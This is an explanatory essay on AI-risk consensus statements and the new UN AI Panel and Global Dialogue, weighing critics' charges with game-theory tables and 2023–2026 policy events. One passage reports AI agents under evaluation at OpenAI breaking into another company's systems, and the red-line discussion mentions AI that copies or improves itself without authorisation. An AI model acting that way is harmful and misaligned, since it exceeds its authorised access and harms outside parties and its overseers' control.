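# Criticisms of Consensus Statements and UN Forums as Routes to Influence over AI Policy

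## The statements, the UN bodies and the charge against them

Since 2023, people worried about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence have tried to influence governments and AI companies partly through consensus statements and United Nations forums. A consensus statement is a short public text that many experts or public figures sign to show agreement on a claim or a demand. The UN forums are a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting on AI governance open to every member state, and both began work in 2026. Critics, including some who share the worry, argue that these efforts earn the cause respect but no power, that a warning becomes weaker when it has to be acceptable to everyone, and that opponents can dismiss the resulting consensus as manufactured. Defenders reply that people rarely act together against a danger until each knows that the others see it, and that somebody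 has to prepare proposals and institutions before a crisis makes governments want them.

### Four statements

Four texts come up again and again in this argument, and their signatories wanted quite different things.

The oldest statement is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols under independent audit. The signatories also called for, among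 other things, new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power and liability for harm that AI causes. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published at the end of March, the institute explained that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on the market. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI scientists to sign, did so on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the research institute he founded. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed, as The Decoder reported in *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*. The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures.

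Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In a single sentence, the signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement names no one who must act and sets no deadline. Its purpose was to show who had signed. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton also signed, as did a US congressman, several Chinese academics and Bill Gates. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*,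 staff verified signatures by email or personal contact.

The organisers explained that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were concerned about the most severe risks, because people found it hard to voice that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Without common knowledge, a hundred researchers may each privately fear a technology but keep quiet because each supposes that the other ninety-nine think the fear is silly. A public list of signatures is an easy way to create it.

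The politics of AI safety changed in January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month. Host governments also dropped "safety" from the summits' names. Britain had held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, but France held an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. A year into this shift, the US delegate told the General Assembly that the UN should not try to regulate technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Advocates of safety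 rules now had much less chance of getting them directly through Washington. But eminent scientists would still sign public statements, and the UN was due to get two new AI bodies, which member states had promised in 2024, before the shift. Organisers of the next statement also cite a precedent for going around the great powers, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle powers and civil society groups produced although the largest military powers refused to join.

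The next statement, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), was launched that September during the UN General Assembly's session. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety led it. The signatories urged governments to agree internationally on red lines by the end of 2026, and wanted those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line here is a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers give examples, such as bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, but the campaign endorses none of them and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing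 prizes, 11 former heads of state and ministers, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

The organisers' road map is more modest than the sentence people signed, which called for an operational agreement with enforcement. For the end of 2026, the organisers propose either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers that launches them. Anyone who judges the campaign in January 2027 will have to decide which target to use.

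The Future of Life Institute published a second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. They came from more varied backgrounds than before, and included the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, Prince Harry and Meghan. In a poll that the institute released alongside the statement, 64% of US adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. The number of signatures grew after the launch. *Prince Harry, Richard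 Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) reported more than 1,000 at the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon put the figure above 50,000, and the statement's website later showed 71,390.

Even the people promoting this text described it differently. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Russell said the text was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

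The four statements differ in kind as well as in wording. One is a demand tied to a date, one is a statement of priority, one is a call for a treaty and one is a conditional prohibition.

| Statement | Whom the signatories addressed | What they wanted | How one could tell whether they got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs, then governments if the labs failed to act | A halt of at least six months to training beyond GPT-4 | Labs stop training, verifiably |
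| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Nobody by name | Priority for the risk of extinction | No agreed test |
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | Governments | An international agreement with enforcement | Such an agreement is in operation by 31 December 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody by name, though a prohibition would need governments | A prohibition until two conditions hold | A prohibition exists (the conditions themselves have no stated measure) |

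The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places the 2025 text between the two from 2023. It prescribes more than a priority but would not stop anyone from building ordinary AI. These distinctions matter for what follows because the public can see when a demand with a deadline has failed, while a statement of priority has no date on which it clearly fails. Still, critics have some reason to treat the four as one campaign, since Bengio and Russell signed all four.

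### What the UN created

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the Secretary-General convened a temporary advisory body on AI in 2023, and its members proposed the two UN bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, in their final report the following year. Member states took up both ideas in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The four-page text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out who takes part in each body and what each may produce.

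The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General picked the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. The members then elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate. Both also signed the Red Lines call.

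Most of the other members work at universities, judging by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. Their fields range from machine learning to space radiation, children's rights and the philosophy of technology. Two are listed for the United States and two for China. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce each employ one member, while OpenAI and Anthropic employ none. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, doubts whether a panel with four members from big American technology firms can avoid industry influence.

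The panel may produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and thematic briefs whenever it sees a need. It synthesises existing research and does not commission its own. Its co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and its first brief in September. The brief covers an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

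Neither governments nor UN officials approve the Panel's findings. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, and one cycle of assessment takes six to seven years, as Oweke explains. Developing countries wanted governments to have at least a limited way to guide the new panel, but richer countries opposed this. As a result, governments cannot edit the Panel's reports, but none has endorsed one either.

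The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart to the Panel, which presents its report there. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The resolution lists seven topics for discussion. Safe, secure and trustworthy systems come first and human oversight comes sixth. The others include capacity gaps in poorer countries, human rights and open-source software. The words "extinction" and "catastrophe" do not appear in the resolution. The Dialogue's first meeting, on 6–7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

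The two ambassadors who chaired those two days issued a summary as the formal outcome. The Dialogue's next round, on 3–4 May 2027, has a slightly harder task. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether, and on what terms, both bodies continue.

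Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules. According to the Panel's FAQ, the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and the Dialogue is not a regulator. Both bodies' remits exclude military AI. The Red Lines organisers had hoped that the Panel would publish a brief on verifiable red lines and that the Dialogue would consult on them, but two of their examples, nuclear command and lethal autonomous weapons, fall largely or wholly outside those remits.

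### Legitimacy, leverage and influence

All this gives the UN bodies a claim to legitimacy, the belief that a body or text has the right to speak on a matter, whether or not it can make anyone comply. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, the British delegate said that trust in its independence and rigour was among the "essential ingredients for the Panel's legitimacy". Oweke argues that a panel can gain political legitimacy at the expense of scientific credibility, or the reverse. Governments grant political legitimacy to institutions they find responsive and representative, while scientific credibility depends on the freedom to report what governments would rather not hear.

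Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by harming or benefiting that party. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, a bill that the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described in 2025, would give American buyers first claim on AI chips from American companies. A government that controlled the order of sales could delay a foreign developer's next model or make it more expensive, and could offer earlier access to chips in exchange for something it wanted. Money or power gives leverage only if the other party gives way. According to the Red Lines organisers, the US Department of War had a $200 million contract with Anthropic in early 2026, but the company still refused to drop the terms that ruled out surveillance of the domestic population and weapons that operate without human control.

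Policy influence here means a change in what a government or AI company does that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the advocacy. If OpenAI had delayed a training run in the summer of 2023 because the pause letter persuaded its managers, that would have been influence. A delay caused by a shortage of chips would not count, even if the letter had been widely covered in the press.

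### Three different charges

Critics often conflate three claims: that this work has no effect, that it has some effect but cannot replace direct influence on governments and companies, and that it does harm. Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, considered the Statement on Superintelligence both counterproductive and silly. These are separate complaints, since a silly petition may have no effect.

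Calling the work ineffective implies that governments and companies would have made the same decisions at the same time without it. An unmet demand is weak evidence for that, because signatories can fail to get a six-month pause and still bring forward a hearing, a budget line or a new office. Better evidence would be plans that officials or executives drew up before a statement and carried out unchanged afterwards, or testimony from the people who made the decisions. One well-documented counterexample would refute the claim in its general form. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement needs a separate test, because its organisers wanted to create common knowledge. That test would require surveys of experts and officials, from before and after the statement, on how many of their peers they believed were worried about extinction.

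Defenders of the statements also bear a burden of proof, because a law or institution that appears after a statement may not have been influenced by it. The UN Panel came after both 2023 statements, but the timing alone does not show that their signatories helped bring it about.

Critics who call the work insufficient accept that it has some effect. They argue that expert agreement will not produce a decision unless somebody also drafts the bill, wins over the minister, or can impose consequences for refusal. To support this, a critic would compare cases with similar levels of expert agreement, some with such leverage and some without, and show that binding rules followed only where there was leverage. Binding rules that came from expert agreement alone would count against the claim. Hardly anyone disputes the claim in this basic form. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed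 the superintelligence statement, said that it was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained. The disagreement is over where to direct effort. Ball prefers practical, incremental work. Mowshowitz also favours that work but doubts it will be enough, and sees no reason why it should crowd out the creation of common knowledge. The criticism is much stronger if the two compete for the same people and money, which is a factual question.

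The charge of harm is the most serious and needs the most proof. A critic has to explain how the harm came about, such as through backlash or lost credibility, and show both that this happened and that it would not have happened anyway. Mowshowitz makes this charge against the pause letter. He declined to sign it in 2023 but was glad of it, and he now thinks he was wrong to be glad. In his view, it weakened the Center for AI Safety's better statement, and opponents have for years used it "as a club" against anyone who voices concern about advanced AI. It is easy to establish that opponents cite the letter, but much harder to show that they were ever open to persuasion or would have lacked other means of attack without it. A legislator who had leaned towards a safety bill and backed away because of the letter would be stronger evidence than any amount of online mockery. Even if the letter's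 badly worded demand did damage, that would not make every public statement a mistake, and Mowshowitz himself signed both the one-sentence statement and the one on superintelligence.

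## Can a UN forum influence the governments that control frontier AI?

Applied to the UN, the charge of ineffectiveness is an argument about who has power over frontier AI. It runs like this:

1. Two countries, the United States and China, host most of the capacity to build frontier AI.
2. At least one of them rejects UN authority over it.
3. The UN's AI bodies have no leverage over either country.
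4. So even complete success at the UN would leave companies building the same systems.

The last line follows from the other three only if we also assume that a forum can influence a government through leverage alone, and some of the best replies dispute that assumption.

### Where the computing power is

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in July that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Journalists added these shares together. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), for instance, described the total as about 90% of the compute that trains the most capable systems.

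The Panel's figure measures only where large AI computing clusters are located. It includes both public and private clusters, and it doesn't separate frontier model training from other uses of AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports the same split for March 2025, but notes that location doesn't determine who owns or can use a machine. Customers abroad can rent many of these machines through the cloud, and some belong to companies headquartered in another country. China's share in the paper's data appears to climb to about 40% by early 2022, but the researchers can't tell whether it really did or whether they had missed too many clusters.

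None of this weakens the argument much. Location is close to the right measure, because a government has legal power over machines on its own soil, whoever rents them. If the researchers missed some Chinese clusters, the two countries' joint share would be higher. The count of models also supports the argument. By the Panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, so the two countries accounted for 88%.

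Private firms produced 91% of those models, so government control mostly consists of the power to regulate companies, which governments may or may not use. The clusters and models are concentrated in two countries, but important parts of their supply chain are elsewhere. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the chips. Each has at least 80% of the world market for its step.

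### What Washington rejected

The United States didn't block the resolution that founded the two UN bodies in August 2025. But a month later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported.

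When the General Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the Panel's members, the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the 193 member states did not vote. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but objected to its Russian expert, who he said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

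According to the United Nations record of the session, the American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" to the Panel "as currently constituted". She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of regulating AI. Neither body has regulatory powers, so her objection makes more sense as a refusal to let them acquire any. The United States couldn't stop the appointments, but losing the vote didn't oblige it to do anything.

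The United States took part in the Dialogue's first meeting in Geneva in July at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But its senior officials had put their effort elsewhere. Less than two weeks before Geneva, the State Department hosted a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. At the summit, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global governance framework and urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement along those lines. So the administration will sign international texts on AI that don't restrict it.

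By September the US position had, if anything, hardened. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that it would watch the technology through its own Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The UN had about as good a chance to influence Washington as it is likely to get the next day, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both asked for international safeguards at a Security Council meeting on AI convened by France. Amodei told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Kratsios replied there that such worries were no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

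Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the administration and its allies as isolated in this view. That seems fair, and it illustrates legitimacy without leverage, because nothing in the record suggests that the United States lost anything it cared about by being isolated.

The refusal is narrower than the speeches suggest, however, because Washington is willing to intervene in frontier AI itself and objects only to others doing so. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Brookings also describes a government hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

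### Leicht's case: conflicting interests

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, explains in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* why this refusal was predictable. He says many safety advocates treat international AI governance as a coordination problem. They accept that governments' incentives are complicated, but assume that a well-designed arrangement would satisfy everyone. Leicht thinks no such arrangement exists at present because the governments' interests conflict.

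Leicht argues that if American politics turned in favour of regulating AI, Congress or the states could do most of it without other countries' agreement. The help the United States wants from other countries lies largely outside AI regulation: manufacturing, military bases, intelligence and support for export controls. An enforceable agreement would also require both great powers to give inspectors access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to training processes, or at least to the institutions that oversee them, and both governments increasingly guard these as strategic secrets. That makes an AI agreement more like disarmament than like the civil technical standards that countries have often harmonised. Leicht argues that China can't simply lead instead, because smaller countries that want American chips and models will be wary of joining a Chinese project.

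Treaties also take years to negotiate, during which governments may change their minds about AI several times. Leicht gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer-market legislation and almost failed when heads of government realized that AI was important and reopened what their officials had settled.

Leicht draws a comparison with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War, despite its cost and good arguments for ending it. It stopped when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little use for more ships. Leicht expects AI agreements to be similarly late, narrow and prompted by some event, and he wants advocates to prepare for that.

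The American record since he wrote fits this account well, but his view of other governments has proved less accurate. He wrote that middle powers, meaning influential countries that do not lead in AI, "care less and know less about AI" than the United States and China. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband also promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. These governments clearly care about AI now, though that does not show they have the means to act on their concern.

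### Two games

Game theory precisely distinguishes a coordination problem from a conflict of interests. Suppose State A and State B must each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. In the illustrative payoffs below, higher numbers are better and A's payoff comes first.

In the first game, both states like mutual restraint best. Each would be worst off if it held back alone.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
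|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by restraining if it expects B to restrain (4 against 3), and by racing if it expects B to race (2 against 1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so two states that would each prefer mutual restraint can end up racing merely because they doubt each other. If *p* is the probability A assigns to B's restraint, A's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from restraining and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. A therefore does better by restraining whenever *p* is above one half.

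A forum can help here without any power to force states to act. If diplomats agree on what counts as restraint, and scientists give both sides the same account of the danger, each state has more reason to expect restraint from the other. The probability each assigns to the other's restraint, *p*, only has to rise from, say, 0.4 to 0.6.

However, a state that secretly plans to race also has a motive to promise restraint, because it gets 3 if the other side restrains and only 2 if it doesn't. B therefore shouldn't give A's promise much weight unless B can check it, which would require the inspections that Leicht thinks neither power will accept.

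The second game changes A's preferences but not B's. A now expects to win a race and prefers racing against B to mutual restraint.

| Conflict game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

Racing now gives A two points more whatever B does. Even if the forum made A certain that B would restrain, A would still race. B can see this, so it races too. A would restrain if racing carried a penalty of more than two points or if restraint earned a large enough reward, and B would then prefer to restrain as well. Penalties and rewards of this kind are leverage, which the Panel and the Dialogue lack.

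The one other way to change A's payoffs, which matters for the Panel, is to change what A believes about the risk. A government might race because it thinks the danger of losing control of AI isn't real. If it came to believe that the race could destroy its own country, its payoffs would change and the second table might turn into the first. Scientific evidence can in principle change that belief, but only if the government trusts the source. Trump has called the existential threat a "hoax", even though the warning came from the heads of American AI companies.

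The evidence is mixed on which of these games the United States and China are playing. Trump's speech sounds like State A in the second table: he said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". But public speeches are weak evidence of what a government would accept in private, and two days later he received Xi Jinping at the White House. The two agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News described it as a safety channel (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The agreement suggests that both governments see some shared interest as well as conflict.

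Governments' incentives to cooperate probably differ from issue to issue. Two governments can race to build better models and still both want to know quickly whether a strange cyberattack came from the other side or from a runaway AI system. The experts whom Brookings convened in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models (those that anyone can download).

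The new channel still poses a problem for defenders of the UN, because the two governments sought assurance from each other directly and seem to have started before the UN bodies had done much. AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). That was nearly two months before the Panel's first report and the Geneva meeting. The debates in New York in September may have put some pressure on both leaders, but nothing in the record shows it.

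### China's participation

Defenders of the UN route often point out, correctly, that China takes part, unlike the United States. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that China called for shared global governance at the Security Council's September meeting. According to Moneycontrol Hindi's *'AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे'* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two biggest AI powers were responsible for keeping the technology under human control.

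The claim was only that at least one great power rejects UN authority, so this reply does not refute it. Three-quarters of the computing power is in the United States, so an American refusal alone would be enough to severely limit a UN forum's influence. China's participation would matter a good deal in an assurance game, where American officials might hold back if they trusted China to do the same, but much less if the United States would race anyway.

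It is also far from clear that China would accept limits on its own frontier models. Like the United States, China did not join the September call for binding safety measures. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, the Chinese delegate asked it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lag behind in AI, as a "core issue". At the Security Council, Ambassador Fu Cong said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, warned against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony", and recommended open-source models. That last recommendation is hard to reconcile with control, since the Panel's report rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of an open model as "almost none". Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) says China has promoted strict sovereignty and non-interference in UN negotiations on digital technology.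 A government with those views can still speak warmly of global governance, because a forum that respects them will never inspect its laboratories.

China is also building its own forum. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the conference there (McNeil, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*). No Western country signed. Speakers at the Brookings meeting called the new organisation more about optics than clear commitments, and some feared that it and Pax Silica would together split AI governance into two blocs.

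### Can middle powers supply the leverage?

A more ambitious reply is that smaller states have power of their own. They control large markets and some of the hardest steps in making AI chips, so together they could penalize the United States or China even if the UN cannot.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht rejects most plans of this kind, including the Red Lines campaign. He suspects that the most powerful decision-makers on AI haven't heard of the Red Lines, and says that the UN has no real power on an issue "if a major power doesn't want it to". Some advocates hope that governments will turn to the Red Lines once AI becomes politically urgent. Leicht sees no way that the United States would let other countries dictate its AI policy even then, because refusing is an easy political win at home.

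He is slightly less critical of market power. He accepts that European law affects American laboratories if a company must change how it develops a model in order to sell it in Europe. But he has doubts about enforcement, because he expects companies to call on the US government, which can threaten retaliation, whenever a rule becomes burdensome. The EU has delayed enforcement of its AI Act several times. There is some evidence against his view. Participants at the Brookings meeting counted the approval of a first European technical standard to support the Act among the summer's successes, though approving a standard is still some way short of collecting a fine from an American company.

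The supply chain is the stronger source of influence. Leicht concedes that countries with substantial positions in chip-making "have real leverage", although he says using it would be "economically suicidal". He has some respect for a paper by the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI because it at least spells out what coercion would require, including a threat by middle powers to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. But he thinks no coalition would hold together to carry out such a plan, since each member would gain by defecting.

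Events in 2026 mostly support him on this point. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, joined Pax Silica in June along with Germany and the EU, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. These moves brought the holders of the two most important chokepoints closer to the United States. According to the Brookings participants, many of the group's members want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, so the dependence is mutual, and the Americans seem to be making better use of it. A government could still join Pax Silica to gain a say in it, and a frightening enough incident might change what the Dutch or the Taiwanese are willing to risk. But no government on record has threatened to withhold chips or machines over AI safety.

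Leicht also argues that the attempt does harm. He thinks publicly announced plans to constrain the United States from abroad have made American officials more hostile to treaties. He also thinks that when advocates ask a government to use its limited influence on a global cause, it becomes less willing to listen to them on other subjects. He would prefer that advocates help middle powers protect themselves against economic shocks and the misuse of AI. He gives no example of a treaty that failed or a minister who stopped listening for these reasons, so his claim is plausible but unproven.

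Even if the middle powers have leverage, it belongs to the Dutch and Taiwanese governments and the EU. The UN adds something only if it helps them use that leverage together, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has a procedure for that. The Security Council can impose obligations on member states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

### Norms without enforcement

Chatham House supports the new UN bodies even though it calls them "mostly powerless". It thinks they could produce norms, or shared expectations of how governments and companies should behave, which "can still be powerful" without being binding. It accepts the critics' points about concentration, refusal and missing leverage, but disputes the conclusion that a UN forum without leverage can have no effect.

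The best evidence that a UN forum can influence these governments comes from outside the UN. The International AI Safety Report is a non-binding expert assessment that Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the Panel, also leads. Participants at the Brookings meeting observed that its categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law, where they shape how people track incidents. The incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a frontier AI law in California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, draw partly on the same report. So a non-binding report seems to have influenced law in both of the countries that matter most, and in the American case it did so without help from the White House.

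Neither example shows a change in what anyone builds yet. Both concern how people classify and report risks, and Chinese and Californian officials might have written similar rules without the report. Still, they show that the argument's conclusion is drawn too quickly. A regulator can learn things from required reports that later justify a restriction, and a legislature can borrow a definition from a scientific panel whatever its national government thinks of the UN.

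According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The UN gives these countries a seat, which an expert report does not, and norms spread more easily among governments that helped write them. However, wide participation helps less with a prohibition on frontier systems than it did with landmines, the precedent that the Red Lines organisers cite. Many states that signed the Mine Ban Treaty had their own mines to destroy, but if a hundred states that train no frontier models renounced them, the same companies would go on training them.

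### A refusal with an end date?

Finally, advocates reply that the American position belongs to one administration. The United States accepted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and even Trump's diplomats let the founding resolution through in 2025. Leicht expects less from a change of government than most advocates do, and doubts that a Democratic administration would welcome foreign regulation of American AI companies. That dispute can't be settled yet, but the timing is a problem for the optimists. The next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029, about three weeks before the terms of the Panel's first members end, and the Dialogue so far has no mandate beyond its 2027 meeting. Other governments will have to decide to keep both bodies going before a new American president could join.

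## What a petition can achieve without a policy mechanism

A petition can fail even when a government agrees with it, whereas the UN's difficulty is that powerful governments refuse. An official who accepts every word of the Statement on Superintelligence still has nothing to put before a legislature, because the statement doesn't specify which systems a prohibition covers, which office looks for them, or what happens to a company that builds one anyway. Critics therefore expect even sympathetic officials to set the petition aside and return to the bills they are already working on.

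Commenters on Hyperdimensional, policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter, harshly criticized the petition. One called it "pure vibes with no definitions, no thresholds". Another called it "a work of politics, not of policy" and compared it to slogans such as "build the wall". But a petition without a policy mechanism may still have some effect, since "build the wall" wasn't an engineering plan either, and an administration later built part of the wall.

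### The October 2025 exchange

Ball argued with several of the statement's supporters in the days after its release, and Mowshowitz collected the exchange. Ball began by asking what a real policy would look like. He argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became technically possible. As Mowshowitz understood the argument, such coordination would create a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which Ball thought worse. Ball thought people could sign the statement comfortably only because it didn't say how coordination would work, and that any version that did "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

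The essayist Scott Alexander replied that people can declare what they value before they have a plan, and work out the specifics once enough of them have done so publicly. He doubted that a prohibition had to take the form Ball imagined and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball granted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. He said he would have kept silent if the text had only said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" condition because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, was surprised because he had supposed that the drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball.

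Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute then said that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

Ball's claim about a global authority has weakened since he made it, partly because of what he later wrote. By July 2026 he worked at OpenAI and had signed a letter about slowing AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Ball wrote then that coordination needn't start globally, because the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with". Ball hasn't contradicted himself, because slowing development is a smaller step than prohibiting superintelligence. But if the two countries could police their own companies and check on each other, they could also enforce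 a good part of a prohibition. A prohibition does need enforcement, and mutual inspection would be very hard to negotiate, but enforcement doesn't obviously require a world authority with unchecked power.

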